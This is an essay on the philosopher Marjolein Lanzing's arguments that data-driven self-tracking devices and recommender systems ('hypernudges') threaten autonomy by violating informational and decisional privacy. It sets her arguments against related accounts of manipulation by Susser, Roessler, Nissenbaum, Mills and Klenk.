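# Marjolein Lanzing on manipulation, autonomy and data-driven persuasive technology

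## Background: self-tracking, nudges and hypernudges

Marjolein Lanzing is a philosopher of technology at the University of Amsterdam who writes about privacy, surveillance and online manipulation. Much of her work concerns self-tracking, which means recording one's behaviour or body with apps and wearable devices, usually to change it. Companies sell these devices as aids to self-improvement, and Lanzing asks when they start to undermine the wearer's autonomy.

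Autonomy here means the capacity to run one's own life by making decisions for reasons one recognises as one's own. Outside influence does not remove it. A woman whose doctor convinces her to take up running still acts autonomously if she accepts the doctor's reasons. Hiding facts that would have changed her mind undermines her autonomy, even if nobody forces her.

Lanzing took her doctorate at Eindhoven University of Technology in December 2019 with the thesis *The transparent self*, about the "quantified self", a label for people who record their lives in numbers. She builds on the privacy theory of Beate Roessler, one of her supervisors. *Life in a time of the quantified self*, a TU Eindhoven news item from the day of the defence, describes the thesis's central tension between apps' promise to give people better control of themselves and the way the companies behind them profit from the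 data at the user's expense. The University of Amsterdam's staff page, *Dr. M. (Marjolein) Lanzing MA MSc*, lists her current project, on facial recognition and risk-prediction algorithms, and her seat on the board of Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group. Her argument about autonomy appears mainly in two earlier articles, "The Transparent Self" (2016), which shares its title with the thesis, and "Strongly Recommended" (2018).

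### Self-tracking and the unknown audience

"The Transparent Self" starts from the claims of the Quantified Self movement, which Kevin Kelly and Gary Wolf founded in 2007 under the slogan "self-knowledge through numbers". Its supporters argue that measurement gives people accurate self-knowledge, and therefore more control over what they do. Lanzing accepts much of this. She describes a woman with Parkinson's disease who brought her own tracking data to meetings with her neurologist and gained more say over her medication doses. She also notes that some studies link accurate monitoring to fewer failures of self-control, although in 2016 she found no concrete evidence that self-tracking works.

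Lanzing's objection concerns the other people who receive the data. Users tend to think of a tracker as a digital diary or an extension of the doctor's office, and she considers both comparisons misleading. Diarists choose what to write down, and law and professional codes bind doctors to confidentiality. People who wear a Fitbit, a wristband that records physical activity, measure themselves in categories that the manufacturer chose and cannot be sure which third parties will see the results. The features that help users keep going when their will is weak also generate more data, which increases their exposure. The wristband is inconspicuous enough to wear day and night, rewards progress, and connects users to groups whose members check on each other.

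As a result, information that people used to share only in one social setting, such as the consulting room, spreads to others, which Lanzing calls "decontextualization." She illustrates the harm with a fictional employee, Charles, whose employer gives him a wearable tracker along with free health insurance. Charles assumes that his medical data will stay private or go only to his physician, but his employer secretly follows the data, discovers that he is diabetic, and looks for a pretext to dismiss him. Following the philosopher Stanley Benn, Lanzing argues that covert observation deceives a person about the world he is acting in. Charles decided to wear the tracker under a false belief about who would see his data, so he cannot fully claim the reasons for that decision as his own.

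Discovery does not repair the damage, because whether Charles then stops tracking, restricts what he records, or cheats by lending the device to someone else, he has to consider how his life looks to his employer. Lanzing adds that an employer who never opens the data still has power over him, because she could open it at any time.

Lanzing concludes that exposure to an unspecified audience often cancels out the gain in autonomy from self-tracking. Her argument is conceptual. She does not measure the gain against the loss, but bases the comparison on the claim that the loss occurs "on a more fundamental level". She limits her conclusion to trackers as companies currently design and use them. As a remedy, she asks for devices that let users delete their data, anonymize it and control who may see it.

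Even a tracker with better privacy settings would still turn the data into advice for the wearer. "Strongly Recommended" is about that advice, which Lanzing assesses using concepts from behavioural economics and law.

### Nudges and Thaler's three tests

Choice architecture is the way options are selected, ordered and presented to people. A cafeteria manager who decides where to put the fruit and the chocolate cake is a choice architect. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the idea famous in their book *Nudge* (2008). They define a nudge as a change in choice architecture that predictably shifts behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Putting the fruit in front of the cake is a nudge, but banning or taxing the cake is not. Nudges work because people make many decisions quickly and without reflection, so they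 tend to take whatever is prominent or already selected.

Suppose that Charles's tracker is a Fitbit-style wristband that comes with the same daily step goal for every buyer. The goal is a nudge because he can easily ignore or change it, but seeing the number on the screen makes him more likely to walk.

Critics worry that nudges can manipulate people, because they exploit habits of mind and offer no arguments. Thaler had his own worries about misuse. In a 2015 *New York Times* column, part of which The Living Library reproduces, he set out three principles:

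- Transparency: a nudge should be open and never misleading.
- Easy exit: opting out should be as easy as possible, preferably with a single mouse click.
- Welfare: there should be good reason to believe that the behaviour will benefit the people nudged.

As far as Thaler knew, the government nudging teams in Britain and the United States had followed these principles scrupulously. He did not say the same of private companies.

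The fixed step goal does reasonably well on all three of Thaler's principles. Charles can see it, he can change it in the settings, and most people benefit from walking more. Lanzing grants, for the sake of argument, that we could tolerate a nudge that meets these principles. She then asks what happens to the principles once the nudge uses large amounts of personal data.

### How a recommender system produces a hypernudge

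In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) coined the term for choice architecture that algorithms personalise and keep adjusting in real time, using large amounts of data. Software arranges the options in a hypernudge, but the person still chooses. Yeung distinguishes this from automated decision-making, in which software makes the decision, as when a payday lender's system grants or refuses a loan.

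Yeung compares a speed hump with Google Maps. Both leave the driver free to choose, since she can take the hump at speed if she accepts the jolt and can ignore a suggested turn. But the hump is fixed and slows an ambulance as much as any other vehicle, while Google Maps recalculates the route using the car's new position and live traffic data. According to Yeung, the data in such a system are used in three ways. They adjust the choices shown to the individual as her behaviour and surroundings change. They also go back to the choice architect, who can store them and reuse them elsewhere. Finally, they reveal trends across the whole population, which lead to further adjustments for each person. Yeung also stresses the difference in scale, since a speed hump affects a car or two at a time, while one algorithmic change at Facebook can affect millions of users at once.

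Lanzing treats hypernudges and recommender systems as the same thing. A recommender system is software that selects and ranks what a user sees, based on data about that user and similar users. The two are not quite equivalent, since a recommender system that revised its suggestions once a month would hardly fit Yeung's definition of a hypernudge, but treating them as the same works well enough for a coaching wristband.

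Charles's wristband could get such a system. The software builds a profile from his steps, sleep, location and earlier responses, then looks for other wearers with similar profiles, a technique known as collaborative filtering. Charles has never gone for a walk after dinner, but if many similar wearers accepted that suggestion after a day at a desk, the software predicts that he will too. It puts the evening walk at the top of his screen, above the morning run. Whatever Charles does next becomes new data for his own profile and those of people like him.

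The behavioural economist Stuart Mills (2022), in *Finding the ‘nudge’ in hypernudge*, writes the underlying calculation as p(Outcome) = f(a, b, c, … N). The letters in brackets stand for any number of inputs, such as the time of day or yesterday's step count, and f turns them into a probability. The system shows the arrangement of options most likely to produce an outcome the company has chosen in advance. The effect on the user depends on that choice, because the same calculation could be used in a wristband that maximises Charles's fitness or in one that maximises the hours he spends in the app.

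Lanzing gives the modest example of a Fitbit that prompts its user to take more steps, based on the user's past performance and that of her peers. She acknowledged in 2018 that most self-tracking devices were still at an early stage. As a sign of where they were heading, she pointed to MyBehavior, a Cornell University app that tailors its health suggestions to the individual. Her criticism therefore covers what trackers could become as well as what they did at the time.

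### Three features that strain the tests

Lanzing names three features that separate hypernudges from ordinary nudges, and argues that together they make Thaler's principles very difficult to meet, perhaps impossible.

Real-time personalisation, which Lanzing calls dynamism, mainly affects easy exit. The coaching wristband can suit each prompt to the wearer and the current hour of their day, whereas the factory step goal is the same for every buyer. Lanzing holds that persuasion becomes stronger, and so harder to decline, as it becomes more personal. Yeung's navigation example suggests a further difficulty, which is that dismissing one prompt does not prevent the next. If Charles dismisses the evening walk with one tap, the software can offer a shorter walk twenty minutes later.

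The wristband's ability to predict behaviour makes its nudges even harder to escape. Adjusting an ordinary nudge takes time, because somebody has to find out whether it worked and then redesign it. The wristband registers the result immediately, and even a refusal improves its predictions by showing which suggestion to avoid next time. It is less certain how much this strengthens the influence. Lanzing cites research in which tailored feedback made online health programmes more effective, but a tailored message is simpler than a system that revises its messages all day.

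Lanzing considers hiddenness the most important of the three, and it bears on all of Thaler's principles. Anyone can see a red arrow pointing to a staircase, but Charles may not notice that software chose the evening walk for him and moved the run down the list, and he may not know what the company hopes to gain from his choice. So the wristband fails on transparency. Opting out also becomes difficult, partly because people do not opt out of an influence they have not noticed, and partly because many services let users refuse the steering only by quitting altogether. If Charles wants his step count without the coaching, he may have to hand back the device and perhaps lose the free insurance.

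Lanzing's case is most open to challenge on the welfare test. She argues that users cannot check whether a commercial choice architect's intentions are legitimate, now or in the future. The point about the future has some force. In November 2019 Google announced that it would buy Fitbit for more than two billion dollars, and *The drawbacks of the digital era*, in the Eindhoven campus magazine Cursor, noted that the deal included the company's database of users' health data. A wearer who trusted Fitbit's motives then had to assess Google's. But Thaler's test concerns the behaviour encouraged, and a walk is good for Charles whatever the company's reasons for suggesting it. Hidden motives matter more when the suggestion is a paid supplement or an insurance policy, whose benefit to the buyer is in doubt.

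### A type of nudge or a system of nudges?

Mills accepts that hypernudges raise new problems but thinks Yeung and Lanzing describe them loosely. He defines hypernudges as "systems of nudges which change over time and in response to feedback", which makes a hypernudge an arrangement of nudges rather than a more powerful type of nudge. Sunstein lists the GPS device among his ordinary examples of a nudge, while Yeung uses Google Maps to explain the hypernudge. On Mills's definition both can be right, because each instruction to turn is a nudge and the navigation system that keeps issuing these instructions is a hypernudge.

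Mills reaches his definition by testing Lanzing's features one at a time, and he splits dynamism into personalisation and real-time change. Personalisation alone does not set hypernudges apart. In one American programme, students applying for financial aid received text messages based on how far they had got with the form, which required a short script but no large body of data. But the texts changed only at set intervals and responded only to the student's own progress. In Mills's view, rapid change and prediction from many sources of data do distinguish hypernudges from other nudges.

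Mills is least convinced that hiddenness sets hypernudges apart, since ordinary nudges can be hidden too. Several experiments have found that nudges still work when people are told about them, though Mills knew of no such experiment on hypernudges. He concedes that people find it much harder to understand how their own actions shape a hypernudge, and he doubts that user controls would solve this. If the wristband let Charles decide how much weight to give "similar users", he would still not know how the software measures similarity.

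This weakens how Lanzing draws her contrast more than it weakens her conclusion. She calls hiddenness the overarching feature and describes it as inherent to the technology. If Mills is right, hiddenness is largely a matter of degree, and a company could reduce it by telling wearers plainly that the device steers them and for what purpose. Her claim about exit, however, becomes stronger. Each prompt on Charles's wristband might pass Thaler's tests on its own, since it is visible, can be dismissed with one tap, and recommends a walk. The difficulty appears only in the sequence of prompts. Mills calls this the burden of avoidance and contrasts it with a speed hump, which does not follow the driver down the road. In support, he cites Lanzing's remark about having to quit the service.

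His account also gives a better reason to doubt the welfare test than hidden commercial motives do. A system that learns from feedback has to experiment, so it makes some suggestions to gather information rather than to help the user. Mills cites reports that Google Maps has sent drivers along slower routes to collect data on poorly mapped roads, and that TikTok periodically shows people videos they may not like to learn more about them. A wristband that suggested a 6 a.m. run to collect data on how Charles reacts would be doing the same, and nobody would have good reason to believe that the suggestion benefits him.

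## Lanzing's argument from decisional privacy

Thaler's principles are advice for choice architects and leave open how the company behind Charles's wristband wrongs him when it ignores them. Lanzing argues that the company invades his privacy in two ways, by collecting information about his decisions and by using that information to interfere with them. She thinks most critics of data-driven technology discuss only the collection, and she wrote "Strongly Recommended" partly to correct this.

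### Informational and decisional privacy

Informational privacy is control over who has access to information about oneself, and to what extent. Lanzing takes the definition from Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967). Whether someone has breached it depends on what people can reasonably expect in a given setting. Patients expect their doctor to keep notes on them, but not to pass the notes to a health insurer. In *Three Dimensions of Privacy* (2018), Roessler explains why this control matters for autonomy. People show different sides of themselves to colleagues, friends and partners, and they could not do so if everyone knew everything about everyone else. She quotes a 1983 ruling in which Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that people who cannot tell what others know about them may be less free to plan and decide for themselves.

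Decisional privacy is protection against unwanted interference in a person's decisions and actions by parties they did not admit or could not reasonably expect. Lanzing builds here on Roessler's earlier work and the work of the philosopher Anita Allen. Lanzing uses "interference" broadly to include commenting on and interpreting someone's behaviour, as well as steering it.

The idea of decisional privacy comes from American constitutional law. In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the US Supreme Court based a right to abortion on a right to privacy, a ruling it overturned in 2022. Some scholars still use the term in a sense close to that origin. In *A Typology of Privacy* (2017), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops and colleagues treat intimate decisions, mainly about sex and reproduction, as the typical case. Roessler starts from the same cases but applies the idea more widely. She argues that if autonomy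 means being at least part-author of one's biography, a person can demand that others treat her way of life as none of their business, even when she lives it in public.

Lanzing adopts the broader sense for her article without defending it against the narrower one. She needs it because deciding to take an evening walk is very different from the decisions at issue in *Roe*. Some of her examples would count under either definition. One is the We-Vibe, a vibrator with a companion app, which recorded how its owners used it and linked the records to their email addresses without their knowledge.

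### Why Lanzing does not appeal to autonomy alone

Even if autonomy is what finally matters, Lanzing keeps decisional privacy as a separate concept because it identifies which party may interfere with which decision in which social context. In her example, a parent hears comments on how she raises her children. Such comments are part of the relationship when they come from her partner, but an intrusion when they come from her boss. She is equally free to ignore both people, so the difference cannot lie in how much autonomy each one's comments take away.

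The boss's remark also shows that someone can violate a person's decisional privacy before that person loses any autonomy. Lanzing describes decisional privacy as a precondition for autonomy, a breathing space in which people work out how to live. She cites the legal scholar Ruth Gavison's point that without it, people who fear ridicule or punishment start to conform, which lawyers call a chilling effect. This breathing space does not require isolation. Lanzing follows the political theorist Jean Cohen, who argued in *Regulating Intimacy* (2002) that people can take many of their values from partners and communities and still claim privacy for the decisions they base on those values.

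Lanzing applies the concept to an algorithm that responds to a user's drinking. It gives her feedback on cutting down, recommends three self-help books, suggests seeing a doctor and lists three nearby, and adds several insurance policies. Lanzing considers this a violation of decisional privacy, even though the user can ignore all of it and plan her life as she pleases. The interference comes from a company with something to sell, and it concerns health, where Lanzing thinks people do not reasonably expect commercial steering. The user also does not know about the algorithm or the incentives behind it.

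Lanzing does not vary the example, but small changes to it can determine whether the recommendation violates decisional privacy. A doctor could recommend the same three books in a consultation without violating it, because the patient came for advice. An employer who recommended them would be intruding, however openly and sincerely she did it. The hardest case is a user who has installed an app to drink less, such as DrinkLess, which Lanzing lists among her examples of self-tracking. This user has asked for feedback on her drinking and may be glad of the books, but she has not asked for insurance offers and would have good reason to object if she learned that insurers had paid to be listed. On Lanzing's definition, one screen of suggestions can therefore contain both welcome help and a violation.

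### The argument and its feedback loop

Lanzing does not number her premises. Written out in order, her argument has six steps:

1. Hypernudges collect data about people's decisions, and users have almost no control over this.
2. Hypernudges use the data to interfere with later decisions.
3. The interference is hidden, and it comes from commercial parties that users do not reasonably expect there.
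4. Hypernudges therefore violate both informational and decisional privacy.
5. Both kinds of privacy protect autonomy.
6. Hypernudges therefore threaten autonomy.

The claims about collecting and using data follow almost directly from Yeung's definition of a hypernudge. The claim about hidden and unexpected commercial parties needs more support, because without those parties the wristband would be no worse than a good coach who takes notes.

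Lanzing links privacy to autonomy through Stanley Benn's account of covert observation, which she had used in 2016 and now applies to influence. People whose decisions are open to secret interference can no longer be certain whether they are acting on their own reasons or the manipulator's. Charles may believe that he walks after dinner because he enjoys it, but he cannot tell whether he would have chosen the walk if the software had put the run at the top of the screen. This uncertainty is a smaller loss than acting on someone else's reasons, so it supports the conclusion that hypernudges threaten autonomy but does not show that they have already taken it away.

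Lanzing also argues that the two violations reinforce each other. She draws on Koops and colleagues, who treat informational privacy as a layer over every other type of privacy. Keeping a decision private, for example, usually includes keeping information about it private. The philosopher Judith Wagner DeCew makes the related point that people often worry about what others know because they worry about what others could do with it.

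With the wristband, the company would record that Charles skips his run after a bad night but tends to accept a walk. After the next bad night, the software would offer him a walk at the hour when he is most likely to agree. In this loop, each loss of informational privacy makes the next interference more effective, and that interference produces new information.

Lanzing gave Cursor a real example of the link between data and timing. She said Maya, an app for tracking the menstrual cycle, sold its users' information to Facebook, which could use it to target advertising. The information was valuable because women are more susceptible to such influence during pregnancy and at a certain phase of their cycle.

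The loop can also reinforce mistaken predictions. A person who has watched thrillers gets more thrillers to choose from, watches them, and so appears to confirm the prediction. The risk is more serious when predictions about a person draw on other people's data. Lanzing imagines a runner whose laps take her through a postcode with poor public health. Regardless of her own health, the software may send her alarming health warnings or advertisements for expensive health products, and an insurer may turn her down. She has no practical way to find the false inference and correct it.

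Lanzing claims only that the two violations often occur together, and each can occur without the other. When Charles's employer secretly read his data but did not try to steer him, she violated only his informational privacy. A colleague who lectures him about his lunch interferes with his decisions without using any stored data. These cases are a good reason to keep both concepts, since a critic who relied on informational privacy alone would have no objection to the colleague.

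Some evidence also supports Lanzing's complaint that scholars neglect the decisional side of privacy. In *Freedom from interference*, the marketing scholar Lena Bjørlo (2024) reviewed 333 papers on privacy in her field and found no explicit mention of decisional privacy. The gap is striking because marketing studies how to influence people's choices.

### Three objections and the question of responsibility

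One of the three objections Lanzing considers is that personal data are simply the price of useful help. She accepts that a technology can support autonomy while collecting data, but denies that it can ever "truly" do so when it violates both kinds of privacy. She also doubts that non-commercial trackers will become widespread, because making money from data is part of the business plan of most viable products. In her thesis she questioned the idea of a price altogether. She told Cursor that nobody minds a baker selling bread, but most people think it wrong to trade in organs, and that it is not obvious whether personal data are more like bread or organs.

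The word "truly" makes Lanzing's reply stronger than her argument supports. The woman with Parkinson's disease gained a say over her medication, and she would keep it even if the manufacturer sold her data. Lanzing herself concludes that trackers can support autonomy in one way while compromising it in another, which leaves open whether a particular user gains more than she loses.

The philosopher Tamar Sharon suggests a different approach to that question. In an article on self-tracking for health, published two years before Lanzing's, she argues that the debate has become polarised between promises of empowerment and fears of discipline. She proposes a practice-based approach, which means studying how people put values such as autonomy into effect in particular activities. Her cases, drawn from the Quantified Self community, include sometimes unexpected forms of autonomy, solidarity and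 authenticity that may challenge both the promises and the fears.

Against Lanzing's reply, Sharon's approach implies that nobody can work out from the concept of privacy alone whether the help is worth the data. This is a fair criticism of "truly", but studying practices has limits when the influence is hidden. Charles can describe what he does with his step count but not steering that he has not noticed. Quantified Self members are enthusiasts who chose to track themselves, so their experience may be a poor guide to that of employees who received a wristband from their boss. Lanzing later joined Sharon's research project as a postdoctoral researcher to study the role of Google and similar companies in health.

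Another objection is that people who use a tracker have consented to how it works. Lanzing replies that consent means little unless people know what they are agreeing to, which is difficult when the practices are hidden. Users also tend to rely on expectations formed before companies collected data on this scale. Even a careful reader of the terms cannot foresee whether the company will change its policy or be sold to a larger one. This reply is convincing against a company that cites a ticked box as consent, but not against one that told Charles plainly how it selects his prompts and who pays for them, and then let him refuse. If he accepted, he would have given the company access to his decisions, and by Lanzing's definition there would be no violation.

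The last objection is that people who dislike trackers can stop using them. Lanzing answers that refusing takes money or access to alternatives, which not everyone has. Employers and insurers also push the devices on people. She mentions the insurers Vitality and Aetna, which adjust premiums for customers who use a tracker and reach health goals. Her main reply is that telling people to stop makes them individually responsible for a political and social problem.

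She repeated this point in public when she defended her thesis in 2019. TU Eindhoven reported her view that policymakers, large technology companies and legislators are responsible, and that it is wrong to respond to such problems by asking people why they haven't left Facebook. In the Cursor interview she added that citizens can hold a government to account, but companies are harder to police.

Lanzing's later research focuses on institutions. In her current project, which the University of Amsterdam lists as running from 2025 to 2029, she argues that "algorithmic fairness" is an inadequate standard for surveillance software because it leaves out unequal power and the institutions in which the software operates. Her subject has changed more than her view. In 2019 she still explained decisional privacy in terms of who has permission to interfere and how much control a person has over the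 interference, and the university still lists online manipulation among her topics. In 2026 she was also writing a popular science book for the Dutch publisher De Bezige Bij, according to PublicSpaces' conference biography *Marjolein Lanzing*.

### What can people reasonably expect?

Much of Lanzing's argument depends on the claim that people do not reasonably expect companies to interfere with decisions about their health or fitness. But she writes about trackers because most people wear them for the personalised feedback. Someone who buys a Fitbit expects the company to give advice about fitness. At most, the buyer does not expect the company's other interests to shape that advice.

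Even that expectation may not last. Roessler writes that convention sets the limits of decisional privacy and that people constantly renegotiate them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on privacy also describes the line between public and private life as thoroughly conventional. If "reasonable" meant only "usual", a company could continue a violation until everyone was used to it, and it would then no longer count as a violation.

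Lanzing therefore has to mean what people are entitled to expect, and she does not say what entitles them. If it is autonomy, decisional privacy no longer serves the separate purpose for which she introduced it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Lanzing cites for the idea that privacy expectations depend on social context, may offer a better answer. Health advice is meant to serve the recipient's health, and an adviser with a secret financial stake corrupts that purpose, however common such advisers become. Lanzing does not develop this answer, but it fits her drinking example well.

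Bjørlo accepts Lanzing's view that the two kinds of privacy complement each other, but notes that existing definitions do not make clear what counts as interference. She defines interference as covert or otherwise unethical encroachment on a consumer's decision-making, as opposed to open persuasion that gives people reasons to consider. This definition is less vulnerable to changing customs, because secret influence can become common and still be secret. But the boss who comments on an employee's children does so openly, so Bjørlo could count this as interference only by calling it "otherwise unethical", which leaves the ethical question unanswered.

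### Missing options, "may violate" and Facebook

Lanzing also objects that recommender systems take options away. An ordinary nudge leaves every option available, but a recommender system may show a user only ten posts out of a hundred. She suggests that one could even call this coercion. But omission alone cannot be the wrong, because a system that displayed all hundred posts would recommend nothing, and newspaper editors have to leave things out too.

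The important questions are why the options are missing and what their absence does to people, and Lanzing's examples are more persuasive when read with these in mind. According to TU Eindhoven's summary of her thesis, Tinder puts some users in a separate category with few matches, which they can leave only by paying. The company withholds options so that it can charge for them. She also cites a study that found Google showed women fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs than it showed men. The harm in that case is discrimination, whether or not anyone intended it.

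Lanzing is also inconsistent about how much she has shown. Early in the article she claims that hypernudges violate both kinds of privacy and so compromise autonomy. In the conclusion she says only that they "may" violate both "under certain conditions". The stronger claim would hold only if hypernudges were hidden by nature, which Mills gives good reasons to doubt. The weaker claim is easier to defend, and her replies to the objections already contain the two conditions it needs, that the interfering party has no proper place in the decision and that the user cannot tell how or why it is steering her. A hospital's adaptive coaching app that explained its purpose and let patients switch the coaching off would be a hypernudge but would meet neither condition.

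The conditions also matter for Lanzing's claim that her criticism extends to Facebook. She reasons that if hypernudges are a problem in devices that people wear to get feedback, they must also be a problem on platforms that steer people without their knowledge. This is plausible for hidden steering. But her argument about trackers also relies on the special position of health, and most Facebook users know that the company earns its money from advertising, so an advertisement for running shoes in their news feed would not surprise them.

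The extension therefore has to be argued separately for each kind of decision. Voting is a strong case, and Lanzing used it herself in 2019 when she explained decisional privacy to Cursor's readers through the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which personal information held by Facebook was used to influence voters without their realising it. People who expect a social network to advertise shoes to them have not thereby agreed to let a political consultancy influence how they vote.

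## Hidden influence: Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, and their critics

In public debate, what Cambridge Analytica did is usually called manipulation. Lanzing also uses the word, but her argument rests on privacy, and she defines manipulation only briefly. In "Strongly Recommended", she follows the political philosophers T. M. Wilkinson and Robert Goodin in defining it as intentionally and covertly steering people's choices through decision-making processes that they would not generally use to make rational decisions. Her example is a choice architecture in which a person notices only one option and therefore picks it.

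A year later, Roessler and Nissenbaum joined the philosopher Daniel Susser to write two articles about manipulation itself. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) defines manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities. Online manipulation means doing this with information technology. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves why they chose as they did.

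The two definitions are similar but differ over rationality. In the longer article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum describe a person who loves martinis, worries about gaining weight, and plans an evening of drinking that she knows she should avoid. Her friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them, and she decides not to drink. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum count this as manipulation because she does not know her friends are behind it, even though she makes a choice that she herself considers better. It is doubtful that the case counts as manipulation on Lanzing's definition, since weighing facts about calories is an ordinary way to reach a rational decision.

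### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

Susser and colleagues distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence with the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late. She persuades them if she argues that customers shop later in summer, or if she offers overtime pay that they can refuse. She coerces them if she threatens to fire anyone who goes home, because that leaves them no acceptable alternative. In both cases, the staff understand what she is doing and decide accordingly. If she makes the same threat without the authority to fire anyone, she manipulates them through deception, because they decide on the basis of a false belief that she planted. Manipulation can also work without a false belief, as when someone quietly reminds a partner of something they feel guilty about to win an unrelated argument.

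Only some nudges are manipulative on this account. A nutrition label helps shoppers think about what they are buying, and they know why it is there. Placing healthy food at eye level in a cafeteria is "plausibly manipulative", according to Susser and colleagues, because it exploits a bias that diners do not notice. They add that the benefit to health might still justify it.

Sunstein objects that "hidden" is too unclear to define manipulation. He asks whether a government that requires graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues answer that it need not, because smokers can easily guess who wants to discourage them and roughly how. Nobody can trace every influence on their choices, so people rely on assumptions that usually hold, and a hidden influence violates those assumptions. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials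 to introduce the warnings so that smokers would drink instead, the public would rightly feel manipulated.

By this standard, the company behind Charles's wristband would not have to explain its algorithm to him. But it would be manipulating him if he assumed the wristband ranked activities by their benefit to his health while an insurer was secretly paying for the ranking.

### The psychiatrist's advertisement

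A banner with a doctor's contact details on a health website is unlikely to manipulate anyone. Susser and colleagues then suppose that the doctor is a psychiatrist and that the advertisement goes only to people the advertiser suspects have depression, at the times of day when they are probably feeling worst. Susser and colleagues would condemn this as manipulative, even if the advertisement is accurate and some of its readers need a psychiatrist.

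Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum argue that manipulation can undermine autonomy in two ways. It can lead people to act towards ends they have not chosen, as when a reader books a costly course of treatment that she would have rejected had she been calmer. It can also lead them to act for reasons that are not their own. The reader may think she simply decided to get help, when the advertiser had chosen the time when she was least able to refuse.

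These two harms correspond to two conditions that philosophers often set for autonomy. The competency condition requires the mental, emotional and social abilities to think through one's options, form an intention and act on it. The authenticity condition requires that a person would, on reflection, endorse her values and motives as her own. Susser and colleagues expect people to be able to examine their decisions in this way in principle, not to do so every time. Covertly arranging someone's choices interferes with her competence to deliberate, and concealing the influence prevents her from judging whether she endorses it.

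Even well-meant manipulation is harmful on this view, because the harm lies in how a person reaches a decision, not in the result. If someone secretly manipulates a friend into eating better and exercising, the friend becomes healthier but can't understand his own behaviour. Susser and colleagues compare him to a person who loses a lifelong bad habit overnight and is pleased, but also confused and suspicious. They accept that manipulation may be justified, for example to save someone's life, but insist that it always does some harm.

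This helps with the welfare test, the weakest part of Lanzing's case against hypernudges. If the company covertly brought about Charles's evening walk, he has lost something even though the walk is good for him.

### Who interferes, and how

The two accounts did not develop independently. Lanzing thanks Susser and Roessler, her supervisor, for their suggestions on "Strongly Recommended". Susser and colleagues cite her article, together with Yeung's, when they describe websites and apps as "adaptive choice architectures". In both accounts, companies learn from surveillance when and how to influence people, and the influence is dangerous largely because it is hidden.

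Lanzing asks who may interfere in a given area of life, while Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum ask how the influence works, so each account covers cases that the other misses. The boss who openly criticises how an employee raises her children violates decisional privacy but does not manipulate anyone. In an example from Susser and colleagues, someone gets a partner to clean the house by lying that the partner's mother is about to visit. The lie makes this manipulation, but it does not violate decisional privacy, because partners are entitled to a say in the housework.

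Both accounts object to the psychiatrist's advertisement, but for different reasons. The difference would matter if a public health service used the same data to advertise a free helpline at the same hours. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would still see a harm because the method is the same, though the benefit might outweigh it. On Lanzing's definition, any objection would depend on whether people could reasonably expect the health service to approach them in this way.

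### Manipulation in plain sight

In *(Online) manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk (2021) argues that manipulation does not have to be hidden. One of his examples is Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising who has no plans to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why and tries to ignore them, yet she begins to doubt her decision. Klenk also borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which a daughter cancels a trip to New York because her father makes her feel guilty about it, even though she can see what he is doing.

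Susser and colleagues had already answered cases of this kind with a second martini example, in which friends openly parade drinks in front of someone who should not have one. Susser and colleagues argue that the friends have coerced her if she cannot resist, and that she has acted on a bad reason if she can resist but drinks anyway. In either case, they argue, the decision is still hers. Calling the first case coercion stretches the word, since the friends neither threaten her nor take away any option.

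Klenk's further objection does not depend on intuitions about examples. Suppose a car salesman flatters a customer to sell her a more expensive model, and she realizes what he is doing. If manipulation has to be hidden, then he did not manipulate her. Klenk thinks this makes the wrong depend on the victim's alertness when it should depend on what the salesman did. He also fears that this view would encourage governments to educate the public instead of restraining manipulators.

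The best reply is Susser and colleagues' distinction between manipulation, which has to succeed, and a manipulative practice, a strategy that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. The salesman's flattery can be a manipulative practice even if one customer notices it. The same may be true of the baby advertisements, because most women who see them know less about targeting than Zaire does. But the distinction does not explain what is happening to Zaire, who understands the technique and still wavers.

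Klenk proposes to define manipulation as careless influence. On this definition, manipulators want someone to do, think or feel something, and choose a method without caring whether it shows that person any reasons for doing so. He applies the idea to push messages from the meditation app Headspace. The designers are manipulating users if they chose whatever messages would increase use of the app, but not if they chose them to show users why mindfulness is worthwhile.

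This definition fits Zaire's case well but also covers much ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children. Klenk accepts that because he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. He therefore needs a separate account of when it is wrong.

Decisional privacy could supply part of one. Lanzing's definition of manipulation requires hiddenness, so Klenk's objection applies to it as much as to the definition it resembles, but decisional privacy can be violated openly. Whether to have children is a private decision even on the narrow, American understanding of decisional privacy, so an advertiser who presses Zaire on it may be intruding no matter how well she understands the method. This conclusion holds only if "reasonably expect" refers to what people are entitled to expect rather than what they can predict, since Zaire can predict the advertisements better than anyone.

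### Does manipulation always cost autonomy?

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock (2019) question the step from manipulation to lost autonomy. They read Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum as treating loss of autonomy as part of the meaning of manipulation, in the way that being unmarried is part of the meaning of "bachelor". In their view, researchers have to show that manipulation leads to a loss of autonomy, just as only observation can establish that many bottles are plastic.

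Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is Breakthrough, an imaginary app that reminds users of their goals, points out how social expectations have shaped them and prompts users to reconsider. A user called Cordula stops seeing several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and on reflection she fully endorses the change. Klenk and Hancock judge that she is autonomous but manipulated, because the app has an overpowering influence on her life. The example will convince only readers who already think that manipulation can be open, since the app does what Cordula installed it to do.

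The articles about calories make a better counterexample. Suppose the woman who gave up her evening of drinking finds out about her friends' plan and is grateful. She considered relevant information and reached a decision she still endorses, so she seems to meet both the competency and authenticity conditions. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum could answer that she did not understand her own decision when she made it. That is a loss, but a small one, and she remains able to run her own life.

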